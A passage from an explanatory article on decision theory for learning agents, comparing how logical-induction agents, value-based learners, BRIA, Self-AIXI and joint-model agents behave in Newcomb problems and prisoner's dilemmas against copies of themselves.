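Agents with $\alpha = 0.1$ defect four times and then cooperate forever. But $m_k$ never falls to zero, because the range includes a policy that always defects. If it levels off at 0.02, agents with $\alpha$ below about 0.0196 never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large $\alpha$ on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a universe with two identical agents is only about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

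### Why self-knowledge does not end the cooperation

After many rounds of cooperation, each of these agents is almost certain that it will cooperate again. This self-knowledge is accurate in the ordinary sense, but not in the stricter sense that Demski's theorem requires for rare actions. An agent may give defection a tiny probability that comes entirely from universes in which both players run a policy that defects at this point. If it considers defecting, it concludes that it is in one of those universes and that its copy will defect too.

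Defection has probability zero in the limit, so Meulemans and colleagues use a sequence of beliefs to define what the agent expects if it defects, much as Taylor does with conditional oracles. In their example, both players cooperate with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. The expected reward is then 1 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation is stable. If each player instead defected independently with probability $\varepsilon$, a defector would almost always meet a cooperator and get nearly 3. Both sequences end in certain cooperation, but cooperating is the better choice only under the first. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when beliefs about untaken actions are independent, their new equilibria reduce to a form of Nash equilibrium.

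The same change would follow if each agent really explored by its own random draw. Nearly every defection would then result from the draw and provide no evidence about the copy's policy. An agent that had learned this would switch to defection, as LIEDT does against a copy that explores on different days.

The agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Does it know its action probabilities? | Does it explore independently of its predictors? | What does it choose? |
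|---|---|---|---|
| LIEDT and LICDT | Yes, in the long run | Only if the predictor can't foresee its exploration | Two boxes if so; one box against an accurate enough predictor if not |
| Value-based learner | It has no model of them | Yes, by assumption | Two boxes if its policy converges |
| BRIA | Not required | Not required | One box if the predictor foresees its action; may cooperate or defect with another BRIA |
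| Self-AIXI | Yes, if its hypotheses include its own policy | The original version does not explore | Defects in a single game against a copy |
| Agent with a joint model | Yes, under the same condition | It does not explore | Cooperates with a copy if its initial $\alpha$ is high enough |

The two theories can therefore agree without logical induction. A simple value-based learner eventually makes the same choices if its policy converges and its draws are independent of everything else. Self-prediction is not enough without such draws, because the agent with a joint model predicts itself accurately but still acts on correlations that CDT would ignore. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor and pseudorandom choices, which would directly connect two of these approaches.

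Current AI agents combine features of reinforcement learners and self-predicting agents. According to Meulemans and colleagues, developers start with a model that predicts sequences of text or other data, then train it further by reinforcement learning. The initial model may treat an agent's own action as evidence about similar agents, while training on rewards can favour ratifiable behaviour. The convergence theorem does not settle which tendency prevails, because it covers only learners that estimate the value of each action. Bell and colleagues leave for future work methods that adjust the policy directly.
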